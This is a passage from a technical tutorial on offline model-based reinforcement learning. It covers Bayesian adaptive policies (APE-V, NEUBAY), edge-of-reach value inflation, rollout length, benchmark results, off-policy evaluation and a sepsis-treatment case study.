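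The penalised agent ignores arm 1 because the penalty $U(a)$ is computed from the log and stays the same however often the agent pulls arm 1 after deployment. If the models' predictions lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty on arm 1 exceeds the one on arm 0 by more than 0.5, even a perfect arm 1 scores below arm 0, whatever the agent observes. An agent could instead be cautious about arm 1 at first and become less cautious as results came in. The experiment does not test that kind of pessimism, so it is evidence only against a fixed penalty.

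### A theorem about the Bayesian advantage

Ni, Derman and colleagues support the Bayesian approach with the theorem discussed earlier, whose margin is negative in the example behind its proof. This theorem, their Theorem 1, is an existence result. For $\gamma > 1/2$, it states that one can construct a log, a set of MDPs $\mathcal{M}$ and a posterior such that, with probability at least some $\delta_0 > 0$,

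$$J(\pi_{\text{Bayes}}) - J(\pi_{\text{worst}}) > K\Big(\sqrt{C(\pi_{\text{worst}})} - \sqrt{\max\big(C_B(\pi^*),\, C_B(\pi_{\text{Bayes}})\big)}\Big).$$

Both returns are in the true MDP. The policy $\pi_{\text{Bayes}}$ maximises the posterior average, $\pi_{\text{worst}}$ maximises the worst case, and $\pi^*$ is optimal in the true MDP. The factor $K$ is

$$K = \frac{8\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta_0)}{|D|}},$$

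where $|D|$ is the number of records. The coefficient $C$ is a form of concentrability based on model error:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi_M}\big[\mathrm{TV}(M, M^*)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\mathrm{TV}(M, M^*)^2\big]}.$$

The numerator measures how wrong a model is on the state-action pairs the policy visits, and the denominator measures how wrong it is on the pairs in the log. $C_B$ averages each over the posterior before dividing. This makes it less sensitive to a single bad model, which is the source of the hoped-for Bayesian advantage.

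The construction behind the theorem has two possible slot machines. In both, arm 0 pays half the time. Arm 1 pays with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$ in the true machine and $\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon$ in the other, and the logger pulls it with a small probability $\mu_1$. We can work out the coefficients directly:

1. The machines differ only on arm 1, where the total variation distance is $2\varepsilon$. A policy that pulls arm 1 with probability $\pi(1)$ therefore has $C(\pi) = \pi(1)(2\varepsilon)^2 / \big(\mu_1 (2\varepsilon)^2\big) = \pi(1)/\mu_1$.
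2. The lowest average reward of such a policy over the two machines is $\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon\,\pi(1)$. The worst-case policy therefore sets $\pi(1) = 0$, and its coefficient is 0.
3. The optimal policy in the true machine always pulls arm 1. The posterior probabilities cancel in $C_B$, so its coefficient is $1/\mu_1$.

The bracket in the theorem is therefore at most $-\sqrt{1/\mu_1}$. With $\mu_1 = 0.01$, 1,000 records, $\gamma = 0.9$, $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta_0 = 1/8$, the right-hand side is at most about $-421$. At best, the theorem then guarantees that the Bayesian policy is no more than about 421 points worse, which is already certain because returns lie between 0 and 10. The proof also sets $\mu_1$ to a constant divided by $C(\pi_{\text{worst}})$, which is zero here.

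The argument for the lemma meant to show the weakness of the worst-case policy never uses the worst-case objective, which is a separate problem. Suppose a static policy, computed from the log in any way, had a probability of at least 7/8 of coming within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal return, whichever machine was the true one. Because $\gamma > 1/2$, a policy that close to optimal would have to pull the better arm more than half the time, so an observer could identify the machine equally reliably by checking which arm the policy prefers. The log is supposed to be too uninformative for that, so every static policy must fall short by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least 1/8 in at least one machine.

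The lemma applies to every static policy, including a static Bayesian one, so it cannot distinguish the two approaches. The argument doesn't apply to an adaptive policy, because how often it pulls arm 1 can depend on the rewards it observes from that arm. That could be an advantage, but the lemma doesn't compare static and adaptive policies.

The proof also assumes that each record contains only a reward, not the arm that produced it. Recording the arm makes the log about $1/\mu_1$ times as informative by the KL formula for logs, or 100 times for $\mu_1 = 0.01$. The lemma's constants would therefore need correcting even if the lemma did separate the two approaches.

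By definition, the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average return over the posterior, so it does at least as well on that average as any worst-case policy. In the two-route example, the Bayes-optimal policy averages 12.97 and the worst-case policy averages 11.96. We can trust this advantage only as much as we trust the prior on the side street.

### When adaptation does not pay

A trial gives up some reward now for a possible gain later. It is a bad idea if the loss may be permanent or if there is no time left to benefit.

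Suppose the first side-street trip risks wrecking the car and ending all trips. The best adaptive policy earns 12.97 without a wreck and nothing with one, so a trial is worthwhile only if the risk is below $1 - 11.96/12.97$, or about 8 per cent. The Bayesian calculation can account for this risk, but a log without side-street trips provides no estimate of it. If an analyst leaves wrecks out of the prior, the resulting policy will try the street anyway, and the agent will learn of the mistake too late to act on it. This is a strong reason for caution with an untried drug. Ni, Derman and colleagues suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

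Whether a trial is worthwhile also depends on how many decisions remain. With a uniform prior on the side street, trying it is worthwhile only if the agent will make at least four trips. In the epistemic POMDP, each episode begins with the posterior from the log, so an agent that makes one trip per episode would never benefit from a trial. But a real agent could carry its belief over from one episode to the next. An analyst should check whether the belief has to be reset between episodes before ruling out adaptation because episodes are short.

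Adaptation also needs feedback. If the agent never finds out whether it arrived on time, its belief doesn't change and the main road remains the best choice. Delay reduces the benefit too. If the agent learns the result of its one trial only after ten more trips by the main road, the expected gain from the trial falls from 0.55 arrivals to 0.21, because only nine trips remain to use what it learned. In medicine, an outcome that takes months to appear may come too late to guide that patient's treatment.

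When the log already contains a nearly optimal action, trying other actions can gain little. If 95 of the 100 main-road trips had been on time, knowing the side street's rate without having to try it would add about 0.03 on-time arrivals over 20 trips on average, while trying it once would lose 0.44.

Whether adaptation helps with an untried action depends on whether the prior or the ensemble gives enough probability to that action being good. Adaptation helps in both the two-route example and the slot-machine experiment, although the data contain no trips on the side street and no pulls of arm 1. Ghosh and colleagues say that adaptation helps little when the data don't suggest several plausible hypotheses, and that no improvement over the cautious route can be expected if their city log has no trips on small roads. The claim about small roads is too strong as a general rule, but it may hold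 for an ensemble whose members all extrapolate in the same way from big roads, because they may give too little probability to a small road being good.

In 2026 results from Ni, Derman and colleagues, memory seemed to matter in some tasks and hardly at all in others. When they replaced the adaptive policy in their algorithm with a static one, the average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL locomotion. On the four AntMaze tasks where the algorithm had some success, it fell from 43.2 to 1.3. They suggest that in locomotion a single observation is often enough to tell which model the agent is in, whereas in a maze the agent has to learn the layout. Another possible explanation for the maze result is that the goal's exact position varies and the agent cannot see it, so remembering where it has already looked could help even if it knew the maze perfectly.

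## Train the policy and watch for inflated value estimates

In the two-route example, an agent can find the best adaptive policy by working backwards through a small table of counts. A robot with continuous states has no such table, so an analyst has to train neural networks to act well across an ensemble of possible environments. The main difficulty is that the value estimates used in training can rise far above any return the policy could earn.

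### APE-V

Ghosh and colleagues made the first attempt in 2022 with an algorithm called APE-V, which uses an ensemble of value functions and no model of the environment. Both the policy $\pi(a \mid s, b)$ and the value functions $Q_k(s, b, a)$ take a belief $b$ as an extra input. The belief is a list of weights, one for each value function. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a transition $(s, a, r, s')$ from the log, and draw a belief $b$ at random. The random beliefs prepare the policy for whatever weights it may reach after deployment.
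2. Calculate the new belief $b'$, with the squared Bellman error standing in for the likelihood, as described earlier.
3. Move each $Q_k(s, b, a)$ towards $r + \gamma\, Q_k(s', b', a')$, where $a'$ is the policy's choice in $s'$ under the new belief. An action therefore gets credit for the information it brings.
4. Adjust the policy to maximise the weighted average $\sum_k b_k\, Q_k(s, b, a)$.

After deployment the agent starts with equal weights and updates them after every step, but the networks no longer change.

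In the room with four doors, Ghosh and colleagues trained an ensemble without beliefs and reweighted it only after deployment. The resulting agent escaped far more often than static policies did, and training with beliefs raised the success rate further. The agent trained with beliefs walked less because it tried nearby doors first instead of going strictly from the most to the least likely door.

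A second test used computer-generated mazes. The agent saw the whole maze as an image. The log contained all four moves from every position in the training mazes, so it lacked data only from the test mazes.

| Training mazes | Single value function | Penalised ensemble | APE-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 23% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 75% | 79% |

The figures are success rates on new mazes, averaged over four training runs. APE-V's reported spread is 4 percentage points in both rows, so its lead with 1,000 training mazes could easily be luck. Its lead with 200 mazes is more convincing, especially since APE-V used only two value functions here.

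Ghosh and colleagues built APE-V on SAC-N, an offline method that trains $N$ value functions and uses their lowest value as its target, and compared the two on D4RL. Five of the locomotion logs they tested come from a half-trained "medium" policy or the training history before it. APE-V beat SAC-N on four of these by 0.7 to 4.2 points and lost on the fifth by 3.3. It also lost by 1.3 to 6.0 points on the three logs that include expert data. Across all 11 datasets, APE-V averaged 72.7 and SAC-N 73.3, so adaptation did not help overall. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that these datasets rarely leave an agent with several distinct hypotheses to choose between.

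SAC-N's low targets make this version of APE-V partly pessimistic. It needs some pessimism because the policy chooses the action $a'$ in step 3, and that action may be missing from the log.

### Why value estimates inflate

Training on a log never corrects the value function's estimates for unlogged actions, and the policy tends to choose the actions whose values are most overestimated.

Rollouts in a learned model let the agent try the missing action and update its value. Most methods limit rollouts to between 1 and 20 steps so that the model's errors don't build up. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that with such short rollouts, the problem occurs with states instead of actions.

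Each update changes the value of the state where a transition starts, using a target that depends on the value of the state where it ends. The last state of a rollout appears only as an end point. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if the agent can reach it from the logged states in $k$ steps, the rollout length, but not in fewer steps under any policy. Training uses the value of such a state in targets but never updates it.

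Suppose an agent in a corridor can stay put or move one position left or right. Staying put earns 0.1 and moving earns nothing, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ no policy can earn more than 10. The log covers positions 0 to 10, and rollouts last three steps. The agent can reach positions 11 and 12 before the last step, but it can reach position 13 only on the last step. If the network's estimate for position 13 is 50, walking there from position 10 seems to be worth $0.99^3 \times 50 = 48.5$, nearly five times the most the agent can earn.

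With a table of values, the error would go no further. A neural network shares its weights between positions, so raising the value of position 12 can also raise the estimate for position 13, which raises the target for position 12 again. If the network's estimate for position 13 is always 2 per cent higher than its estimate for position 12, each update multiplies the value of position 12 by $0.99 \times 1.02 = 1.0098$. After 1,000 updates, it is about 17,000 times larger.

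To separate this problem from model error, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator and left the rest of the method unchanged. The average score of MOBILE, a leading penalised method at the time, fell from 96.7 to 38.5 over nine D4RL locomotion datasets, and its score on one hopping-robot dataset fell from 112.6 to 6.1. Under the usual account of uncertainty penalties, the change should have helped, because a perfect model needs no penalty. The running robot was an exception, as two of its three scores were almost unchanged.

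The size of the estimates is also evidence that the inflation comes from the end states. In a run with a learned model and no penalty, the value estimates for a walking robot passed $10^{10}$. The model's rewards averaged about 4 per step, the same as in the true environment, and rewards of 4 per step add up to only 400 at $\gamma = 0.99$. In a small two-dimensional task with known dynamics, Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states in training. This was enough for the agent to learn the task.

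The practical remedy, RAVL, trains several value functions and uses the lowest value as the target, as SAC-N does. Taking the minimum has a milder effect in rollouts than on a log, where it lowers the value of any action unlike the logged ones. Rollout actions are already the policy's own, so the minimum mainly lowers the value of edge-of-reach states. On the same nine datasets, RAVL averaged 93.8 with a learned model and 96.0 with the true simulator.

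Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties had been working largely by accident. The penalties are high far from the logged data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. The direct evidence for this overlap is modest, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.49 between one method's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value functions. But the experiment with the true simulator shows that dropping a penalty can leave value estimates unprotected against inflation. A Bayesian method that averages over models has no penalty, so it may have the same problem.

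### How rollout length changes the error

Longer rollouts offer protection without a penalty, because they give less weight to the guess at the end. Ni, Derman and colleagues extend an argument of Sims and colleagues to policies with memory. Suppose a policy runs for $H$ steps in a model, both are deterministic, and the updates work backwards from the last state:

1. Let $\xi_j$ be the error in the value $j$ steps before the end, compared with the policy's value in the model. At the end itself the error is $\xi_0 = \epsilon$.
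2. The target for each value is a reward plus $\gamma$ times the next value, so it carries over $\gamma$ times the next value's error. The network may also miss its target by up to $\delta_j$. Together these give $\xi_j \le \delta_j + \gamma\,\xi_{j-1}$.
3. Applying this $H$ times gives

$$\xi_H \le \gamma^H \epsilon + \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \gamma^i\, \delta_{H-i}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma^H$ is 0.95 for 5 steps, 0.53 for 64 and 0.08 for 256.

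This bound leaves out the model's own errors. To include them, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each step of the model differs from the true MDP by a total variation distance of at most $e$. One such step can change the expected return from that point on by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\epsilon$ now be the largest error at the end compared with the true value, and ignore the $\delta$ terms. Adding up the discounted errors gives a total of at most

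$$\frac{e\,(1-\gamma^H)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \gamma^H \epsilon.$$

The table shows this bound for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 50$, where the largest possible return is 100:

| Rollout length | Model error 0.001 per step | Model error 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 | 52 |
| 64 | 31 | 74 |
| 256 | 13 | 96 |
| 512 | 10 | 100 |

The bound is a weighted average of $\epsilon$ and $e/(1-\gamma)^2$, and a longer rollout shifts weight from the first to the second. With these numbers, longer rollouts lower the bound if the model error is below 0.005 per step and raise it if the error is above that.

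A model's accuracy usually varies across states. By the same arithmetic, one more step lowers the bound if the model's error at that step is below $(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon$ and raises it otherwise. A rollout should therefore continue through familiar states and stop where the model becomes unreliable. No fixed length can do this. The analyst knows neither $e$ nor $\epsilon$, so a practical method needs a proxy for them.

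### NEUBAY step by step

NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", is the algorithm that Ni, Derman and colleagues presented in 2026. It uses ensemble disagreement as the stand-in:

1. Train 128 dynamics networks on the log by maximum likelihood, and keep the 100 that best predict held-out records.
2. Calculate the disagreement $U(s,a)$ at every state-action pair in the log. The largest value becomes the threshold.
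3. Choose one of the 100 models, and take the beginning of a real trajectory from the log, up to a random step. The policy reads this history and then continues the episode in the chosen model, which stays the same for the whole rollout.
4. End the rollout when the disagreement exceeds the threshold, when the known rules of the task end the episode (for example, because the robot has fallen), or when the episode reaches its maximum length.
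5. Train the policy and the value functions on the real history and the imagined continuation, then return to step 3.

Rollouts start partway through real trajectories because a rollout from the first state might never reach situations that arise late in an episode. When a rollout ends at the disagreement threshold, the value function still estimates what would have come next, and the agent is not penalized for getting there. MOReL, an early pessimistic method, also stops rollouts where disagreement is high, but it gives the agent a large penalty.

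The threshold compares disagreements with each other, so their scale doesn't matter. In the robot-arm example, the disagreement at a force of 5 is only 0.05, although the error is 3. But the largest disagreement within the log is about 0.006, so NEUBAY's rule would still stop the rollout. The rule would not stop a rollout that drifts into a wrong but familiar state, as happened with the camera-image models of Berger and colleagues.

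Two design choices make long rollouts workable. The first is layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each network layer to a fixed overall size. Without it, prediction errors can compound, and an error that grows by 5 per cent per step is more than 250,000 times larger after 256 steps. With it, the predicted change in state at each step cannot exceed $\sqrt{k}\,\lVert W \rVert$, where $k$ is the width of the last hidden layer and $W$ contains the output weights, so the predicted state's distance from its starting point grows at most linearly with the number of steps. This rules out explosions, though the predictions can still be wrong. Ni, Derman and colleagues compared models with and without layer normalisation on 18 combinations of training log and test log. Without it, the worst errors exploded in 16 combinations and the typical error in 12, while neither exploded in any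 combination with it.

The second choice is the form of the memory. The policy and the value functions each use a recurrent network, which reads an episode one step at a time and carries a summary forward. This summary replaces APE-V's list of weights, so the agent never explicitly works out which of the 100 models fits best. Episodes can last 1,000 steps, and a small change in the network's parameters can alter the summary more as the history grows. Ni, Derman and colleagues therefore train the recurrent networks 3 to 300 times more slowly than the rest.

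NEUBAY still uses some pessimism. It trains ten value functions and uses the lower estimate from two randomly chosen ones in each target, a standard precaution in online reinforcement learning. Ni, Derman and colleagues don't count this as conservatism because it isn't aimed at actions missing from the log.

### Results on 33 datasets

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method with a learned model |
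|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY has a lower average score than the best pessimistic method on every benchmark. On Adroit, ReBRAC, a pessimistic method without a learned model, scores even higher, at 35.2.

NEUBAY has the best mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and Ni, Derman and colleagues find 3 of these leads statistically significant. The largest lead is on a medium log from a walking robot, where NEUBAY scores 106.4 and the next best method scores 95.5. Three of the seven leads are smaller than one point.

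The averages hide a pattern that depends on the log. Ni, Derman and colleagues sort the datasets by quality, meaning how well the behaviour policy performed, and by coverage. They then count how often NEUBAY is the best method or statistically level with it:

- Low quality: 5 of 11 datasets.
- Medium quality and moderate coverage: 5 of 7 datasets.
- Medium quality and narrow coverage: 3 of 15 datasets.

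A method that stays close to the log gains little if the behaviour policy was poor. Staying close works well when a competent policy did nearly the same thing every time, and such a log also has little variety from which to learn a model.

The counts somewhat favor NEUBAY, because a method with erratic results is harder to tell apart from the best one. On a log of random actions by the hopping robot, NEUBAY scores 24.5 and the best method scores 33.4. The two count as level in the test because NEUBAY's six runs have a standard deviation of 28.5. An analyst who can deploy only one policy should consider that spread as well as the average.

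NEUBAY fails most clearly on AntMaze. It scores 74.4 in one version of the smallest maze, but 0.0 and 0.5 in the two versions of the largest, where the best method scores about 60. The only reward comes at the goal, so the policy has nothing to learn from if no rollout gets there. The trained agents often stay near the start or run into walls. The logs are little help because a planner guided the robot along narrow corridors, so they rarely record what happens elsewhere.

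Ni, Derman and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. The methods they compare against were tuned the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but an analyst who has only logged data cannot choose settings this way.

### What the ablations show

Rollout length matters more than anything else in NEUBAY. The table gives its average score on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets under different rules for ending a rollout:

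| The rollout ends when | Average score |
|---|---|
| disagreement exceeds the largest value in the log | 80.1 |
| disagreement exceeds 99.9% of values in the log | 69.6 |
| disagreement exceeds 99% of values in the log | 45.1 |
| disagreement exceeds 90% of values in the log | 22.5 |
| it has lasted 256 steps | 70.6 |
| it has lasted 10 steps | 24.8 |
| it has lasted 3 steps | 14.8 |

A small increase in the threshold can make rollouts much longer. If rollouts visited the same pairs as the log, they would last about 10 steps on average with a 90 per cent threshold and about 100 with a 99 per cent threshold. Ni, Derman and colleagues report that at the highest threshold, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps in 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes.

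With short rollouts, the estimated values rose far above the returns the policies earned, as expected from the $\gamma^H$ argument. Across all benchmarks, 16 datasets had scores of 5 or less at the 90 per cent threshold. The running robot again did better than the others, scoring 98.7 with 10-step rollouts on its medium-expert log, while the hopping and walking robots scored below 5 on theirs. Those two robots can fall and end an episode early, which may make inflated values more harmful, but neither paper tests this. The score on the simplest maze even rose with the 90 per cent threshold, from 66.1 to 86.0.

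Adding a penalty gives a less clear-cut result. Ni, Derman and colleagues subtracted $\lambda$ times the disagreement, measured relative to its average in the log, and kept the rest of NEUBAY unchanged:

| Benchmark | $\lambda = 0$ | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
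| D4RL Adroit, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| D4RL AntMaze, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The last two rows leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scored about zero. No single penalty helps much on any benchmark, and large penalties hurt on all of them. The comparison is slightly biased against penalties, because the other settings were the best ones for $\lambda = 0$.

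A penalty can still help a lot on a particular log. On the hopping robot's medium log, a penalty of 0.2 raises the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Picking the best of the five penalty values for each D4RL locomotion dataset would raise the average to 86.8, above the best pessimistic method. Part of that gain would be luck, because the highest of five noisy scores tends to overstate performance. Picking the best value also again requires access to the true environment. Still, the results suggest that long rollouts and a well-chosen penalty work better together than either does alone.

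Memory contributes little to the D4RL locomotion scores. Using a static policy lowered the average by 4.3 points, but the whole drop came from one dataset, the hopping robot's replay log, where the score fell from 110.6 to 47.2. On the other 11 datasets, the static policy averaged slightly higher, at 78.4 to 77.4. The locomotion benchmarks are therefore good evidence for long rollouts but provide little evidence of the value of adapting after deployment.

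Replacing the method for training the value functions with SAC, a simpler standard algorithm, lowers the D4RL average to 70.3. Combining SAC with the 90 per cent threshold, which shortens rollouts, lowers it to 23.6, so short rollouts lower the average much more than the change of algorithm does.

### Other Bayesian methods and newer results

Earlier methods with Bayesian elements mostly kept short rollouts, pessimism or both. Ni, Derman and colleagues point out that two of them, MAPLE (2021) and MoDAP (2024), train a recurrent policy on an ensemble of models, as NEUBAY does. MAPLE uses rollouts of at most 20 steps and an uncertainty penalty, and averages 61.3 on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets.

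MoDAP also limits rollouts to 20 steps but uses no penalty, and it averages 74.5. It keeps adjusting the models during policy training so that they stay different from one another. This may prepare the policy for more situations, but the models change without any new data, so they no longer represent a fixed posterior.

*Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* handles rollout length differently. Its method combines targets from rollouts of several lengths, weights them by the ensemble's uncertainty, and then chooses a deliberately low estimate. Its average of 79.3 is within a point of NEUBAY's.

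*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses planning to improve the policy. Tree search simulates many possible continuations from a situation and spends more simulations on the promising ones. In the Bayes-adaptive form, each simulated step also updates the belief about which model is right, so the search can weigh what a trial would reveal against the reward it might lose. The method also adds an uncertainty penalty. Ni, Derman and colleagues discuss the method but leave it out of their benchmark tables.

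The strongest recent results still involve some pessimism or reweighting. PSPO and PhyB, which reweight an ensemble, both score slightly higher on average than NEUBAY on D4RL locomotion. ADM-v2, also from 2026, runs rollouts for full episodes of up to 1,000 steps and adds a penalty. According to Ni, Derman and colleagues, its long rollouts help most when the penalty is strong, and very long ones can lower the score when the penalty is light. A penalty discourages the policy from exploiting model errors that build up over a long rollout, so the results of NEUBAY and ADM-v2 both suggest that the best rollout length depends on how much pessimism is used.

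### Symptoms and remedies

The clearest sign of inflated value estimates is that they far exceed the return the policy achieves. The analyst can't observe that return before deployment, but can run some checks with only the log and the learned models.

Any value estimate above the largest possible return is wrong. If no reward exceeds 4 and $\gamma = 0.99$, that limit is 400. An estimate below the limit can also be badly inflated, so the analyst should run the policy to the end of an episode in the learned models and compare the discounted returns with the estimated values at the starting states. If the rollouts return 120 on average and the value function predicts 350, the estimate is inconsistent with the models, and the likely cause is the value guesses at the ends of the training rollouts.

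If the two figures agree but both are far above anything in the log, the policy may have found a real improvement or an error in the models. Withholding part of the log and testing the models on it, as described earlier, can help distinguish the two.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Values exceed the ceiling or the returns of complete rollouts | Values at the ends of short rollouts | A higher threshold, or the lowest of several value functions as the target |
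| Values and complete rollouts both far exceed the log's best returns | Errors in the models, or a real improvement | Tests on withheld data, then a lower threshold or a penalty |
| Predicted positions or speeds leave the physical range | Model errors that build up | Layer normalisation |
| Scores get worse when the model gets better | A penalty that was also holding down values at the ends of rollouts | Longer rollouts, or RAVL's minimum |

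A policy can improve early in training and fail later, so an analyst who checks the values only at the start would miss the failure. In the two-dimensional task of Sims and colleagues, performance improved for the first 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to head for states with inflated values. By about round 160, it was reaching edge-of-reach states and its performance had collapsed.

Ni, Derman and colleagues also suggest training the recurrent part more slowly and lowering the discount factor. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the weight on the final guess of a 64-step rollout from 0.53 to 0.04. The lower discount factor also changes the task, because a reward 100 steps away then counts for 0.6 per cent of an immediate one instead of 37 per cent. In a maze whose goal is several hundred steps away, the agent would have almost no incentive to go there.

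## Judge the policy and decide what data to collect next

Off-policy evaluation means estimating one policy's return from a log that another policy produced. Like training, it requires data on the outcomes of the actions that the policy being evaluated would take. If the log has no side-street trips, an analyst can't measure how good a side-street policy is, just as an agent can't learn one.

### Reweighting the log

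Suppose the log contains $N$ trajectories with returns $G_1, \dots, G_N$. The importance-weighted estimate of a policy's return is

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is how many times more likely the trajectory is under $\pi$ than under $\pi_\beta$. A trajectory's probability is a product of factors for the environment and the policy's choices, and the environment's factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel in this ratio. The method therefore needs no model of the environment, but it needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, which the analyst usually has to estimate. It also fails under hidden confounding.

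For example, suppose the driver takes the side street on 10 per cent of trips. The log has 90 trips by the main road, 54 of them on time, and 10 by the side street, 8 of them on time. We want to estimate the on-time rate of a policy that picks either route with equal probability. Each main-road trip gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ and each side-street trip a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The estimate is $(54 \times 0.56 + 8 \times 5)/100 = 0.70$, halfway between the two observed rates of 0.6 and 0.8.

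The ten side-street trips carry half the total weight, so this estimate is less reliable than 100 records would suggest. The effective sample size measures the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

It equals $N$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single record has all the weight. It is 36 here and 10 for a policy that always takes the side street.

The problem gets much worse over a sequence of decisions because the ratios multiply. If a deterministic policy matches the logged action 80 per cent of the time, it matches every action in a sequence of 13 decisions about 5 per cent of the time. If it matches 50 per cent of the time, it matches only one such sequence in 8,192.

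Adaptive policies are especially hard to evaluate this way. The best adaptive policy in the two-route example tries the side street first and leaves it if that trip is late. If the side street's true on-time rate is 0.8, and the log has 1,000 sequences of 20 trips by the driver who takes the side street 10 per cent of the time, about three sequences will match the policy. In almost certainly all of them, the first trip was late and the driver then kept to the main road. After an on-time first trip, a matching sequence would need a long run of side-street trips, which this driver almost never makes. The matching sequences therefore average about 11.4 on-time arrivals, although the policy's true value is about 15.

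### What happens at uncovered actions

Importance weighting is valid only if the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. The original log has 100 main-road trips, 60 of them on time, and its behaviour policy never takes the side street. If the new policy picks each route with equal probability, every logged trip gets a weight of 0.5, and the estimated on-time rate is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. This amounts to assuming that side-street trips are never on time.

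A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. This usually makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. Here it gives 0.6, which amounts to assuming that the side street is exactly as good as the main road. For a policy that always takes the side street, every weight is zero, so dividing by $N$ gives 0 and dividing by the sum of the weights gives $0/0$, which is undefined.

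Other methods fill the gap with a model. A doubly robust estimate starts from a model's predictions and uses weighted records to correct them. For a single decision with predicted reward $\hat r(a)$, it is

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat r(a) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(a_i)\big).$$

If the policy always takes the side street, the correction is zero and the estimate is just the model's prediction for the side street. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) trains a $Q$ function for the new policy on the logged transitions. When the policy would choose an unlogged action in the next state, the training target includes the network's extrapolated value for that action. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence that either estimate is accurate if both extrapolate the same way.

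### Posterior intervals and bounds

An analyst can report a range instead of a single estimate. The table compares two kinds of range for the expected number of on-time arrivals in 20 trips: 90 per cent posterior intervals and the bounds over the consistent set. The main road's rate is fixed at 0.6.

| Policy | $\text{Beta}(1,3)$ | $\text{Beta}(1,1)$ | $\text{Beta}(3,1)$ | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
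| Always side street | 0.3 to 12.6 | 1 to 19 | 7.4 to 19.7 | 0 to 20 |
| Side street on 10% of trips | 10.8 to 12.1 | 10.9 to 12.7 | 11.5 to 12.8 | 10.8 to 12.8 |

The posterior intervals depend on the prior for the side street. The bounds use no prior and hold for every MDP that agrees with the log, and their width is proportional to how often the policy takes the uncovered action. With only 100 main-road trips, the bounds should also allow for error in the main road's estimated rate. Using a 95 per cent confidence range for that rate widens the second row's bounds to about 9 to 14.5.

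The bounds for the side-street policy are too wide to guide a choice, but they show that any narrower range comes from the prior. The posterior interval is more informative if the prior has some basis. An analyst who reports only a posterior interval may lead a hospital or a regulator to think that the data alone support it.

### Sepsis treatment from hospital records

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, reported that the treatments their learned policy chose were on average reliably better than those human clinicians chose.

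The 2018 paper grouped patients into 750 states and treatments into 25 combinations of doses, with one decision every four hours. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. The training records covered 17,083 admissions to one teaching hospital, and the final test used 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Weighted importance sampling gave an estimated median value of 56.9 for the clinicians' policy and 84.5 for the AI policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI policy's recommendations.

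To address coverage, Komorowski and colleagues excluded transitions with fewer than five records, so the policy could choose only among treatments that clinicians had used. For the evaluation, they also softened the policy so that it took its recommended action 99 per cent of the time and some other action 1 per cent of the time. This gives every patient a nonzero weight but does little to increase the effective sample size. If the 24 other actions share the 1 per cent equally, a single clinician action that differs from the recommended one divides a patient's weight by about 2,400, other things being equal.

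Months earlier, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had shown how serious the problem could be. The team, which included three of the AI Clinician authors, trained a similar policy on sepsis records and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 patients had a nonzero weight, and their stays lasted 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment, only 167 patients had a nonzero weight.

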